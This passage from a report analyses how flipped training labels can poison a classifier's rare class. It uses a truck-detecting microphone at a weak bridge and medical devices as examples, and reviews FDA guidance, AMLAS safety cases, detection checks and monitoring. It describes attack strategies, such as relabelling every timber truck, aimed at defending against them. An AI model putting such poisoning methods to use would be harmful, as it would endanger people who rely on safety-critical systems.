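To look for those, the developers can rank the other clips by how closely they resemble a known truck and have the expert review them from the top. They should measure resemblance with a network that was not trained on the suspect labels, because those labels may teach a network to treat trucks as cars. If the top 10% of the ranking contains 40 of the 50 missing trucks, the expert can restore those 40 labels. The remaining 10 flips affect 5% of the class, and an ideal classifier then misses only trucks with clean odds below about 1.1.

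The ranking could miss a whole group. If the attacker relabelled every refuse truck, none of the clips still labelled "truck" may sound like a refuse truck. The developers can reduce this risk by clustering all the other clips and having the expert listen to a few from each cluster. If the refuse truck clips form their own cluster, the expert needs to hear only one of them to discover the relabelling.

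The table gives the time for one listener who needs ten seconds per clip. The number of clusters and the 10% cut-off are only examples. Overlaps between the checks would reduce the total slightly.

| Check | Clips | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every clip labelled "truck" | 150 | 0.4 |
| Top 10% of other clips by resemblance to a truck | 985 | 2.7 |
| Five clips from each of 100 clusters | 500 | 1.4 |
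| All three checks | 1,635 | 4.5 |
| Every clip in the training set | 10,000 | 27.8 |

Two independent listeners, each paid $50 an hour, could do all three checks for about $450. Having them check the whole set would cost $2,800. A medical image set of the same size would cost about $22,000 to check if two specialists each charged $200 an hour and spent two minutes per image.

Developers can test the ranking before they rely on it. They take 50 verified trucks, label them as cars in a copy of the data, and count how many the ranking puts in its top 10%. This takes less work than searching the rest of the data at random. If ten trucks remained among the other 8,865 clips, the expert would have to play about 2,300 of them for a 95% chance of hearing at least one, which would take more than six hours. The test is realistic only if the 50 trucks include unusual ones, because a careful attacker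 would choose those.

The listeners should not see the current labels, which could influence their judgement, and should not work for the firm that supplied the labels. If they disagree about a clip, the developers can look for other evidence, such as camera footage, or leave the clip out of training. But in a rare class, the difficult clips may be the ones the model most needs, so leaving out too many would make it worse at recognising the trucks that are hardest to tell from cars.

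## What standards and regulators require

Separate test sets, second listeners and signed labels cost money, so developers may skip them unless a customer or regulator asks for them. For a rare class, it matters whether the regulator mentions data poisoning and asks for results on each class and evidence of where the data came from. The rules vary by product and country. In the United States, the FDA reviews many medical devices before manufacturers can sell them, and it has written in some detail about training data. Other rules cover cars, aircraft, microphones that count trucks, and AI systems sold in the European Union.

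### Recommendations and law

The most relevant text is the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), which covers what manufacturers should submit when they ask to sell a device that uses AI. Its recommendations, marked by the word "should", are not binding, and manufacturers can take another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA had still not finalized the draft at the start of October 2026. For the 2026 fiscal year, it had put the final version on its "B-list" of documents to publish if resources permit. It has since made the document a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The final version could therefore appear by the end of September 2027, and its wording may differ from the draft.

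Some cybersecurity duties are already law. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of "cyber devices" to have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and to supply a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in the device. The FDA's final guidance document *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) explains how to comply.

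This law is better suited to attacks on a finished device than to data poisoning. A cyber device must be able to connect to the internet, but an attacker poisons the training data before the device exists. Suppose a contractor relabels dangerous heart rhythms as normal, and the manufacturer trains a bedside monitor on those labels. If the monitor cannot connect to the internet, it is not a cyber device, even though its model has learned from poisoned data. A software bill of materials would not help either, because it lists the code that runs the model but not the recordings used to train it.

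The FDA's recommendations cover more devices than the law does. They apply to any device with software that raises security concerns, even if it doesn't connect to a network. The FDA expects manufacturers to do more security work where the risk is higher, and says that a simple, unconnected thermometer, for example, may need few security controls. The risk of poisoning, however, depends more on who can edit the training data than on the device's connections, so a manufacturer that assesses only the device could underestimate it.

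### How the FDA treats data poisoning

The FDA's draft describes data poisoning as the deliberate injection of "inauthentic or maliciously modified data". A flipped label fits this description. The agency also warns that attackers could alter training data to make a model biased, plant a backdoor during training, or exploit biases in a pretrained model that the manufacturer obtained. An attack on children's X-rays could count as either data poisoning or model bias, because it poisons the data and biases the model against one group.

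Manufacturers should cover such risks in their threat models and security risk assessments. The FDA suggests hashes, anomaly detection, data cleansing and adversarial training against data poisoning. Its other suggestions in the table are for forged data that bias a model or make it overfit. The last column shows how each control applies to label flips in a rare class.

| Control | What it does | Likely effect on flipped labels in a rare class |
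|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hashes | Show whether a file has changed | Expose later edits if they cover the labels, but not labels that were false from the start |
| Anomaly detection and cleansing | Find and remove unusual or incorrect records | May find false labels, but may also remove genuine rare examples |
| Adversarial training | Trains a model on deliberately altered inputs | Probably little, because the recordings are unaltered |
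| Differential privacy | Limits the influence of each record | Weakens false and genuine examples alike |
| Secure multi-party computation | Lets several organisations train a model without revealing their data to one another | Makes the labels harder to inspect |
| Watermarking | Marks a model to prove who owns it | None |
| Continuous performance monitoring | Tracks how well the model works over time | May reveal the damage if someone tracks the rare class |

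Differential privacy shows why a general defence can be a poor choice for a rare class. In its strict form, changing k training records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most

e^(kε)

where ε is a setting that the developers choose. A smaller ε gives more protection. In the truck example, the attacker flips 50 labels. With ε = 0.01, this could multiply a given truck's chance of being missed by at most e^0.5, or about 1.6.

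The same limit applies to the 200 genuine truck clips. If a model trained with other clips in their place would classify a certain recording as a truck 1% of the time, a model trained on all 200 could do so at most e² times as often, or about 7% of the time. This setting would therefore protect the model from the attacker by preventing it from learning to recognise trucks. With ε = 1, the model could learn about trucks, but the limit on the effect of 50 flips would be a factor of e⁵⁰, which is useless as a guarantee. The actual effect of an attack could still be much smaller.

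The FDA also recommends at least two kinds of security test. In *fuzz testing*, testers feed malformed inputs to the software to see whether it fails. This would not expose a flipped label, because the recording and the label have a normal format. In *penetration testing*, testers try to break into the system. They might find a way into the annotation table if the manufacturer includes it in the test, but an annotator with permission to edit the table doesn't need to break in.

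The FDA draft connects device security to data security. In the section on data management, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe how they store training and test data, including how they track versions and keep the data secure. Manufacturers that follow this advice would have to consider the security of the annotation table as well as the finished product.

### Results for rare conditions

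For a device that gives a yes-or-no diagnosis, the FDA lists sensitivity and specificity among the suitable measures. It wants manufacturers to report the uncertainty in these figures, usually with a 95% interval, and generally does not accept an estimate alone as the basis for the main analysis. This is much stricter than asking for overall accuracy. For a device meant to detect one rare condition, the most relevant measure is sensitivity, which is the recall for that condition.

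Sensitivity can still hide failures on a rare class when a positive result covers several conditions. Suppose a heart monitor should raise an alarm for any dangerous rhythm, and it is tested on 300 patients with such rhythms, three of whom have ventricular flutter. If the monitor raises an alarm for 292 of the other 297 patients but misses all three with flutter, its sensitivity is still 97%.

In the draft, the FDA also asks manufacturers to analyse results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and by disease variables, hospital and recording equipment. This could include separate results for flutter, as a disease variable, and for children, as an age group. If a manufacturer makes a specific claim about the device's performance in a group, that group has to be large enough to support a statistical conclusion. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients, so that the results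 have some meaning.

This exception weakens the protection for rare groups. A manufacturer that makes no claim about children could test its pneumonia detector on ten children with pneumonia. If the device finds nine of them, its true sensitivity for children could be from about 60% to 98%. That result would rule out a complete failure, but a moderate loss of sensitivity from poisoning could easily go unnoticed. If large samples were required for every group, a study could take years because some patients are so hard to find.

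The FDA's advice on test data may do more to expose poisoning than its advice on security testing. The FDA says test data should generally come from different hospitals than the development data, and manufacturers should keep the test data away from the people who build the model. It suggests at least three hospitals or health systems in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. With the data separated this way, an insider who can alter labels at one training hospital would have no access to the test labels, though the separation would be weaker if the same annotation firm labelled both sets.

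The agency also warns against treating repeated measurements from one patient, such as the flutter annotations in the MIT-BIH database, as independent.

Software that rejects poor-quality recordings before making a diagnosis can make a device look better by excluding difficult cases. The FDA also recommends checking how many cases the software rejects and recalculating the results as if the device had failed on all of them. Suppose a test includes 300 patients with a disease, the software rejects 30, and the device detects 250 of the remaining 270. Its sensitivity is 93% without the rejected patients but 83% if they count as missed. Developers could apply the same check to a filter that searches for poisoned records.

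### Evidence of where the data came from

The FDA asks for a good deal of information about both training and test data. It recommends that manufacturers:

- name the hospitals or other institutions that supplied the data, and say when they collected it;
- explain why any existing database is suitable;
- describe how they removed incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records;
- describe the annotators' expertise, training and instructions;
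- explain how they checked the annotations, settled disagreements and planned to deal with incorrect labels;
- explain how they generated any synthetic data and why it suits its purpose.

The agency recommends that each annotator work without knowing the others' decisions. Where clinicians' judgements define the correct answer, it also asks how many clinicians took part and how much they disagreed. These figures would help a reviewer decide whether a high error rate among children's X-rays goes beyond ordinary disagreement.

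These recommendations mostly concern whole data sets, whereas provenance, as used in the example of the 50 flipped trucks, requires a history of each label. A manufacturer could accurately report that three qualified annotators labelled 10,000 recordings between March and June without revealing that someone changed 50 of the labels in July. Developers could find the changes through version control, but only if they compare the versions and ask who changed the labels. The FDA asks for a description of version control, so its reviewers might not see the actual changes.

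The recommended quality checks also include controls against human error in data collection. These may catch an attacker who makes obvious mistakes, but a check for missing or badly formatted entries can miss a plausible false label that an annotator enters deliberately.

Protecting patients' privacy can make individual labels harder to verify. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe how they anonymise or de-identify sensitive data. If nobody keeps a link between an X-ray and the original patient record, a reviewer cannot check a suspicious label against the radiologist's report. To reduce this problem, the hospital can give each image a code and keep the list that connects codes to patients. The manufacturer could then ask the hospital to check a label without learning the patient's name.

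Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws in the United States and Europe may also restrict audits across several hospitals and comparisons between patients. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a compromised hospital makes a shared pathology model misclassify a rare cancer. They estimate that the attack would take more than a year to detect, partly because the shared system hides where the false data came from. This is another expert estimate, but it is plausible because a single hospital may have too few cases of a rare disease to notice a pattern.

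### Safety risks and security risks

The FDA treats security risk management as a separate process from safety risk management, which follows the international standard ISO 14971. The agency explains that the two processes differ in the possible harms they cover and the factors analysts use to assess risk.

Flipped labels illustrate the second difference. If the 50 wrong labels in the truck example were random errors, the probability that all of them would affect trucks would be less than one in 10⁸⁰, and a safety analyst could reasonably ignore that possibility. But anyone who can edit the annotation table can mislabel 50 trucks as easily as 50 cars.

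A security analyst would ask who can edit the table, how hard it is to do so unnoticed, and what an attacker might gain. This is the right approach to the threat, but the analyst may record the result only as "corrupted training data", which leaves out that 50 changes are a minor problem among the cars and a disaster among the trucks. For a medical device, the clinicians know which rare condition is most dangerous to miss and the security team knows who can alter its labels, so they have to combine what they know to see the risk.

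The FDA wants manufacturers to connect their safety and security risk management processes. It advises them to treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities or weak security controls as a reasonably foreseeable failure and to address it in the design. It also refers them to AAMI TIR57 and ANSI/AAMI SW96, two industry documents on how safety and security teams can work together.

A further recommendation is that controls for security risks should not create safety risks, or vice versa. A filter for poisoned data creates a safety risk if it deletes genuine cases of a rare heart rhythm, so the safety team should review what the filter removes from each dangerous class.

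### After the device goes on sale

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. These reports may not reveal a poisoned model, because someone must first notice that the device made a mistake. If a monitor fails to raise an alarm for a dangerous rhythm, the hospital may attribute the patient's death to the disease. Mitra and colleagues cite a study in which more than 80% of reported events involving machine-learning devices concerned problems with acquiring data. Such problems may be the most common, but a missing or garbled reading is also easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis.

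The FDA recommends that manufacturers themselves look for changes in performance, noting that users may be less likely to notice a decline when a device is part of a highly automated process. A good monitoring plan would track the device's results, changes in the patients and faults in the incoming data, and would explain how the manufacturer will correct any problems. To protect a rare class, the plan would also need to track that class separately.

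Whether the FDA requires a monitoring plan depends on how the device reaches the market. Many devices use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally does not require a plan for these devices unless the rules for that type of device include one. It may require a plan for a new type of device, and it can make one a condition of premarket approval, the strictest route.

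A monitoring plan could miss an attack that poisoned the model before its first release, because there would be no decline to observe. To detect such an attack, the manufacturer would need an independent estimate of how many cases the device should find.

Retraining a model after its release gives an attacker further opportunities, because it brings in new recordings and labels. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on plans that let a manufacturer get specified changes authorised in advance, without a new submission for each one. If a plan covers retraining, the manufacturer should check the new labels and test the rare class again before each release, because the original test results apply only to the old model.

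### What manufacturers disclose

Public documents give an incomplete picture of how manufacturers deal with these risks. Mitra and colleagues examined the summaries of machine-learning devices that the FDA had authorised, using data up to April 2025. For more than 65% of the devices, the summary either gave no information about how the manufacturer had assessed security or described a method the researchers considered inadequate. No summary from before 2014 mentioned a security risk assessment, but such mentions have become more common since.

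The 65% figure combines missing information with methods that the researchers judged too weak, so it does not show that 65% of manufacturers ignored security. A manufacturer may also have submitted a fuller assessment to the FDA without publishing it. Because Mitra and colleagues focused on false readings during use, their figure is little help in estimating how many manufacturers had checked their training labels for tampering.

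Abtahi and colleagues write that regulators and clinical validation procedures rarely require tests of a model's resistance to deliberate attacks. The FDA's draft would improve on this by asking manufacturers to consider poisoning explicitly. But a manufacturer could pass fuzz and penetration tests and still not know whether a few false labels would stop the model from recognizing a rare class. A more direct test would be to flip some of that class's labels in a copy of the training data, retrain the model and measure the change in the class's recall.

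The draft would also make the public summaries more informative. Most of them currently omit sensitivity. The FDA recommends that the summaries describe the size and source of the training and test data, the patients' characteristics, and how the manufacturer kept the two sets independent. It suggests a *model card*, a short standard description that can include sensitivity with its uncertainty, known failures, and groups with too little data. Manufacturers could still leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

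The table sets out how the draft answers the three questions. All of its answers are recommendations.

| Question | The FDA's draft of January 2025 | Remaining weakness for a rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name data poisoning? | Yes, with suggested controls | The two minimum security tests are unlikely to find flipped labels |
| Does it ask for results per class? | Partly, through sensitivity and results for subgroups, including disease variables | Groups can be small if the manufacturer makes no claim about them |
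| Does it ask for evidence of where data came from? | Yes, including hospitals, dates, annotators' expertise and version control | The descriptions may not show who changed an individual label |

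## A worked safety argument for one rare class

The FDA's draft lists evidence that manufacturers should submit, but someone still has to explain why that evidence is enough, which is the purpose of a safety case. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is one method for writing a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements on the model, data, training, verification and deployment.

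Each stage ends with an *argument pattern*, a template diagram that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The diagram breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reader can check, such as a test result. It also marks the assumptions that a claim depends on.

The University of York's *AMLAS Tool User Guide* (2022) refers to version 1.1 of the guidance, which seems to be the latest numbered version. The newest account of the method, the journal article *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), revises the deployment stage.

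Neither the 2021 guidance nor the 2025 article mentions data poisoning. Hawkins and colleagues mention "adversarial behaviours" once, as a possible cause of bad inputs after deployment. Paterson and colleagues recommend an "adversarial mindset" for collecting test data, but they mean looking for difficult cases. By contrast, the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning as a risk that distinguishes AI from other software.

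AMLAS can cover poisoning, but developers have to add the security requirement themselves. Hawkins and colleagues tell them to include such a requirement if it affects the safety of the model's output, and a flipped truck label clearly can affect that safety.

### From a weak bridge to a recall requirement

This example and its figures are invented. A road leads to an old bridge that is too weak for trucks. Signs ban them, but about 1,000 of the 500,000 vehicles that take the road each year are trucks. A microphone stands beside the last place where a truck can turn round, and a signal turns red when a model recognises the sound of a truck.

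The hazard is a truck crossing the bridge. The bridge's owner accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse per year, and engineers estimate that each crossing has a 1 in 700,000 chance of causing a collapse. The owner can therefore accept up to 700,000 / 10,000 = 70 truck crossings a year.

Trucks cross either because the model misses them or because the driver ignores the red signal, which 2% of drivers do. If R is the model's recall for trucks, the requirement is

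1,000(1 − R) + 0.02 × 1,000R ≤ 70

which gives R ≥ 930/980, or about 95%. At that recall, the model misses 50 trucks a year and another 19 drive through the red signal.

Paterson and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning for a self-driving car that has to detect stop signs. They start from a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then consider how many signs the car will pass and how many video frames show each one. They arrive at a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, but do not show the arithmetic.

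False alarms need a limit too. If the signal turned red for 1% of other vehicles, it would stop about 5,000 of them a year, compared with 950 trucks. Drivers might then learn to ignore it. If 5% of truck drivers ignored it instead of 2%, the required recall would rise to 98%.

A model with an average recall of 95% can also fail completely on one type of truck. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 trucks carry timber. A model that misses all 50 and detects every other truck has a recall of exactly 95%. If loaded timber trucks are the heaviest vehicles on the road, the estimate of 1 in 700,000 is too low for them, so the engineers should set a separate recall requirement for timber trucks.

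### From requirements to data

Under AMLAS, data requirements should address relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the bridge, the recordings should come from similar roads and microphones and cover rain, night and timber trucks. They should also have correct labels and include enough trucks.

Balance is the requirement most likely to mislead. Paterson and colleagues ask for equal numbers of every sign in their road-sign example, but they find too few of some wildlife warnings and merge those into one class. That may be harmless for wildlife signs, but merging trucks with buses would remove truck recall from the results, just as merging children with adults removed child recall in nuScenes. Hawkins and colleagues also let developers keep an imbalance if they record and justify it, which is the better choice here.

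To support label accuracy, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that several people agree on each label, that experts check samples, and that the data come from diverse sources. They had honest mistakes in mind, but all three measures also make an attack harder. The developers could add a fifth kind of requirement, integrity, meaning that no single person or company can change the truck labels unnoticed.

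### Evidence for each claim

Suppose three suppliers provided a training set of 20,000 recordings, 400 of which are of trucks. Supplier A provided 200 of the truck recordings. The table shows how the developers could support five claims, and what could still be wrong.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The truck records are what the suppliers say they are | Signed recordings and labels, microphone logs, delivery lists | A supplier can sign a false label |
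| The labels are correct | Two outside listeners relabel all clips labelled "truck" and the other clips that most resemble trucks | Unusual trucks labelled "car" may not resemble the known ones |
| The model recognises at least 95% of trucks | A guarded test on 300 independent trucks, with at most eight missed | Few timber trucks in the test, hidden triggers, false test labels |
| The result does not depend on one supplier's labels | Retraining without each supplier | Suppliers may use the same annotation firm |
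| A few flipped labels cannot change the answer | A certificate from a vote of separately trained models | It covers at most ten flips if each model needs 20 trucks |

The signatures behind the first claim also help the developers recover from an attack. According to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), signatures limit undetected corruption to new data, so the developers can return to an earlier version they know is good.

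The guarded test needs a representative sample of trucks. AMLAS keeps verification data away from the developers, but Paterson and colleagues expect that data to contain more difficult cases than normal traffic does. Recall on that data does not estimate recall at the bridge, so the developers need a representative sample to test the 95% requirement and a separate set of difficult cases to look for weaknesses. Collecting a sample of 300 trucks would take nearly four months of traffic.

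Retraining without a supplier means removing all of that supplier's recordings, including those labelled "car", because any trucks with flipped labels would be among them. But removing supplier A's recordings also halves the number of trucks, which could lower recall even if every label is correct. For comparison, the developers should retrain several times after removing the same numbers of trucks and other vehicles at random from all suppliers. If recall is 93% to 95% after the random removals but 97% without supplier A, that supplier's data probably did harm, though poor microphones could explain the result as well as an attack could.

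This test is inconclusive if supplier A provided the only recordings of timber trucks. Training on its false labels would make the model miss timber trucks, but removing its recordings would leave the model no examples to learn from. The developers would have to record timber trucks themselves.

### A second sensor

AMLAS covers the learned component. Paterson and colleagues say developers should combine it with guidance on the whole system, which can include safeguards that keep working when the model fails.

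The owner could add a camera with its own model and turn the signal red if either model recognises a truck. Suppose an attacker relabels every timber truck as a car in the annotation table that the developers use to train both models. Each model then misses all timber trucks, which are 5% of all trucks, and 5% of the other trucks, giving it an overall miss rate of 9.75%.

If the two models failed independently, they would both miss a truck 0.0975² = 0.95% of the time, or about 10 times a year. But they miss the same timber trucks. Even if their other errors are independent, the number missed by both is

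50 + 950 × 0.05² ≈ 52

This is five times the first estimate and slightly more than the 50 misses the requirement allows. Using different sensors protects against noise and darkness, which affect one sensor more than the other, but not against a false label that both models learned.

A scale in the road would be a better second sensor. It can apply a fixed weight limit without learning from labels, and it measures weight, which is what endangers the bridge. If it detects 90% of trucks of every type, it would catch about 45 of the 50 timber trucks that the sound model misses. But the developers should not also use this scale to label the training data. If it read too low, it would let trucks pass, and its labels would train the sound model to treat them as cars.

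How the system combines its sensors also matters. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency braking system whose camera model looks for a pedestrian only where the radar has already detected an object. The car brakes only if both succeed, so the camera can't compensate when the radar misses a pedestrian. Two sensors with independent errors that each detect 95% of trucks would together detect 99.75% if either could turn the signal red, but only about 90% if both had to detect the truck.

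### A cautious default

The signal could also turn red whenever the model is unsure, for example when it gives "truck" a probability of at least 10%. Lowering the decision threshold in this way protects well against random flips.

This safeguard does not help much if the attacker relabels every timber truck, because the model then learns to classify timber trucks as cars, possibly with very high confidence. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would probably fail too, because the training data contain many similar recordings with the wrong label.

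The safe default depends on the hazard. SMIRK's detector for unfamiliar inputs, which the team calls a safety cage, is meant to prevent the car from braking for things that are not pedestrians. At the bridge, an unfamiliar sound should instead turn the signal red, because stopping a car for a minute is much less dangerous than letting a truck through.

### How long monitoring takes

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* warns that a model's high overall performance may not extend to rare conditions. Under the guidance, manufacturers and hospitals should agree on how they will monitor the model and have fail-safes ready. At the bridge, monitoring the model requires someone who knows which vehicles were actually trucks.

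Suppose a contractor watches camera footage of a random 10% of passages, about 137 a day. These include only about 100 trucks a year. If a test needs n trucks, it takes on average

n / (trucks per day × share of passages checked)

days to collect them. The next table gives the smallest tests that have at least a 90% chance of detecting the loss and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if recall is still 95%. It counts from the day recall falls.

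| Recall falls to | Checked trucks needed | Raise the alarm if the model missed at least | Time needed | Trucks missed in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 2 | 15 days | 28 |
| 70% | 16 | 3 | 58 days | 48 |
| 85% | 77 | 8 | 281 days | 116 |

A collapse in recall therefore shows up within weeks, but a moderate loss can last most of a year and let more trucks through than a collapse would before anyone detects it. The contractor would check only about five timber trucks a year, so even if the model missed every one, finding two misses would take nearly five months on average.

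This test compares recall with the requirement rather than with an earlier model, so it can also detect poisoning that was present from the start. The person checking the footage must not rely on the model's output or the original labels.

The contractor could monitor faster by checking every vehicle that the scale identifies as heavy. These vehicles would include about 900 trucks a year, so finding 16 trucks would take less than a week. These checks would not cover trucks that the scale misses, so the random checks should continue.

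The owner also needs a plan for responding to an alarm. Paterson and colleagues suggest switching to another component or mode of operation. If the bridge relied on the scale alone, about 118 trucks a year would cross, over the limit of 70. That rate might be acceptable for the week it takes to station a guard, but not for the months it could take to find the false labels and build a new model.

### When nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack

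Such a detailed argument could create false confidence. NCC Group (2026) describes assurance cases as typically showing that a system's risks are understood and reduced to an acceptable level. The owner can estimate how often microphones break, but has no figures for how often suppliers are dishonest.

Suppose the model's recall is 97% if the labels have not been poisoned and 30% if they have. Its expected recall is at least 95% only if the probability of poisoning is below about 3%. An owner who assumes 1% will conclude that the bridge is safe, and one who assumes 10% will conclude that it is not. Neither has evidence for the number, though a professional-looking document could make either one seem justified.

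For most attacks, the safety case does not need to estimate how likely an attack is. The guarded test measures the finished model's recall, whatever happened to its training labels, and a model that recognises 30% of trucks has practically no chance of missing only eight out of 300. The likelihood of an attack still matters where the test is weak, such as for timber trucks, hidden triggers and false test labels. In those cases, the developers can state what an attacker would have to do. For example, an attacker who wanted to get timber trucks across the bridge undetected might have to corrupt a supplier's labels and tamper with the scale. A reader can check whether the same company has access to both.

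This reply seems right for attacks that make the model miss trucks in general. For attacks on rare types of truck, it replaces an unknown probability with a list of conditions. That is more honest, but the owner still can't judge from the list whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The owner could test the argument by paying someone to flip 100 truck labels in a copy of the data, including those of all the timber trucks, and seeing whether the developers' checks find the flipped labels.

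### Published safety cases

SMIRK is probably the most useful published example for sensor-based learning, because Borg and colleagues released the software, the data and the complete safety case. The system brakes for pedestrians on country roads, but only in a simulator. Its safety case consists of 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes. One requirement is that the model miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

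The safety case by Borg and colleagues does not address poisoning. It follows ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a car's functions work as designed but not well enough. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, so the team left security out and gave it low priority in the design. The case is still a good model for connecting a requirement to data and tests, but a developer who copied it for the bridge would have to add the evidence on suppliers and labels.

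Paterson and colleagues describe several other uses of AMLAS, including a complete safety case for a wildfire alert system, organised around the two hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the space company Craft Prospect applied the method to a simulated wildfire-monitoring mission. A real fire is a rare critical class, so wildfire detection is more like the bridge example than most, but neither description mentions poisoned training data.

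In another case, deployment of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed hazards that had not been identified during design. For example, the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. These problems prompted a reassessment of the original hazard analysis. The bridge's owner should expect similar surprises and revise the safety case when, for instance, a new sawmill doubles the number of timber trucks.
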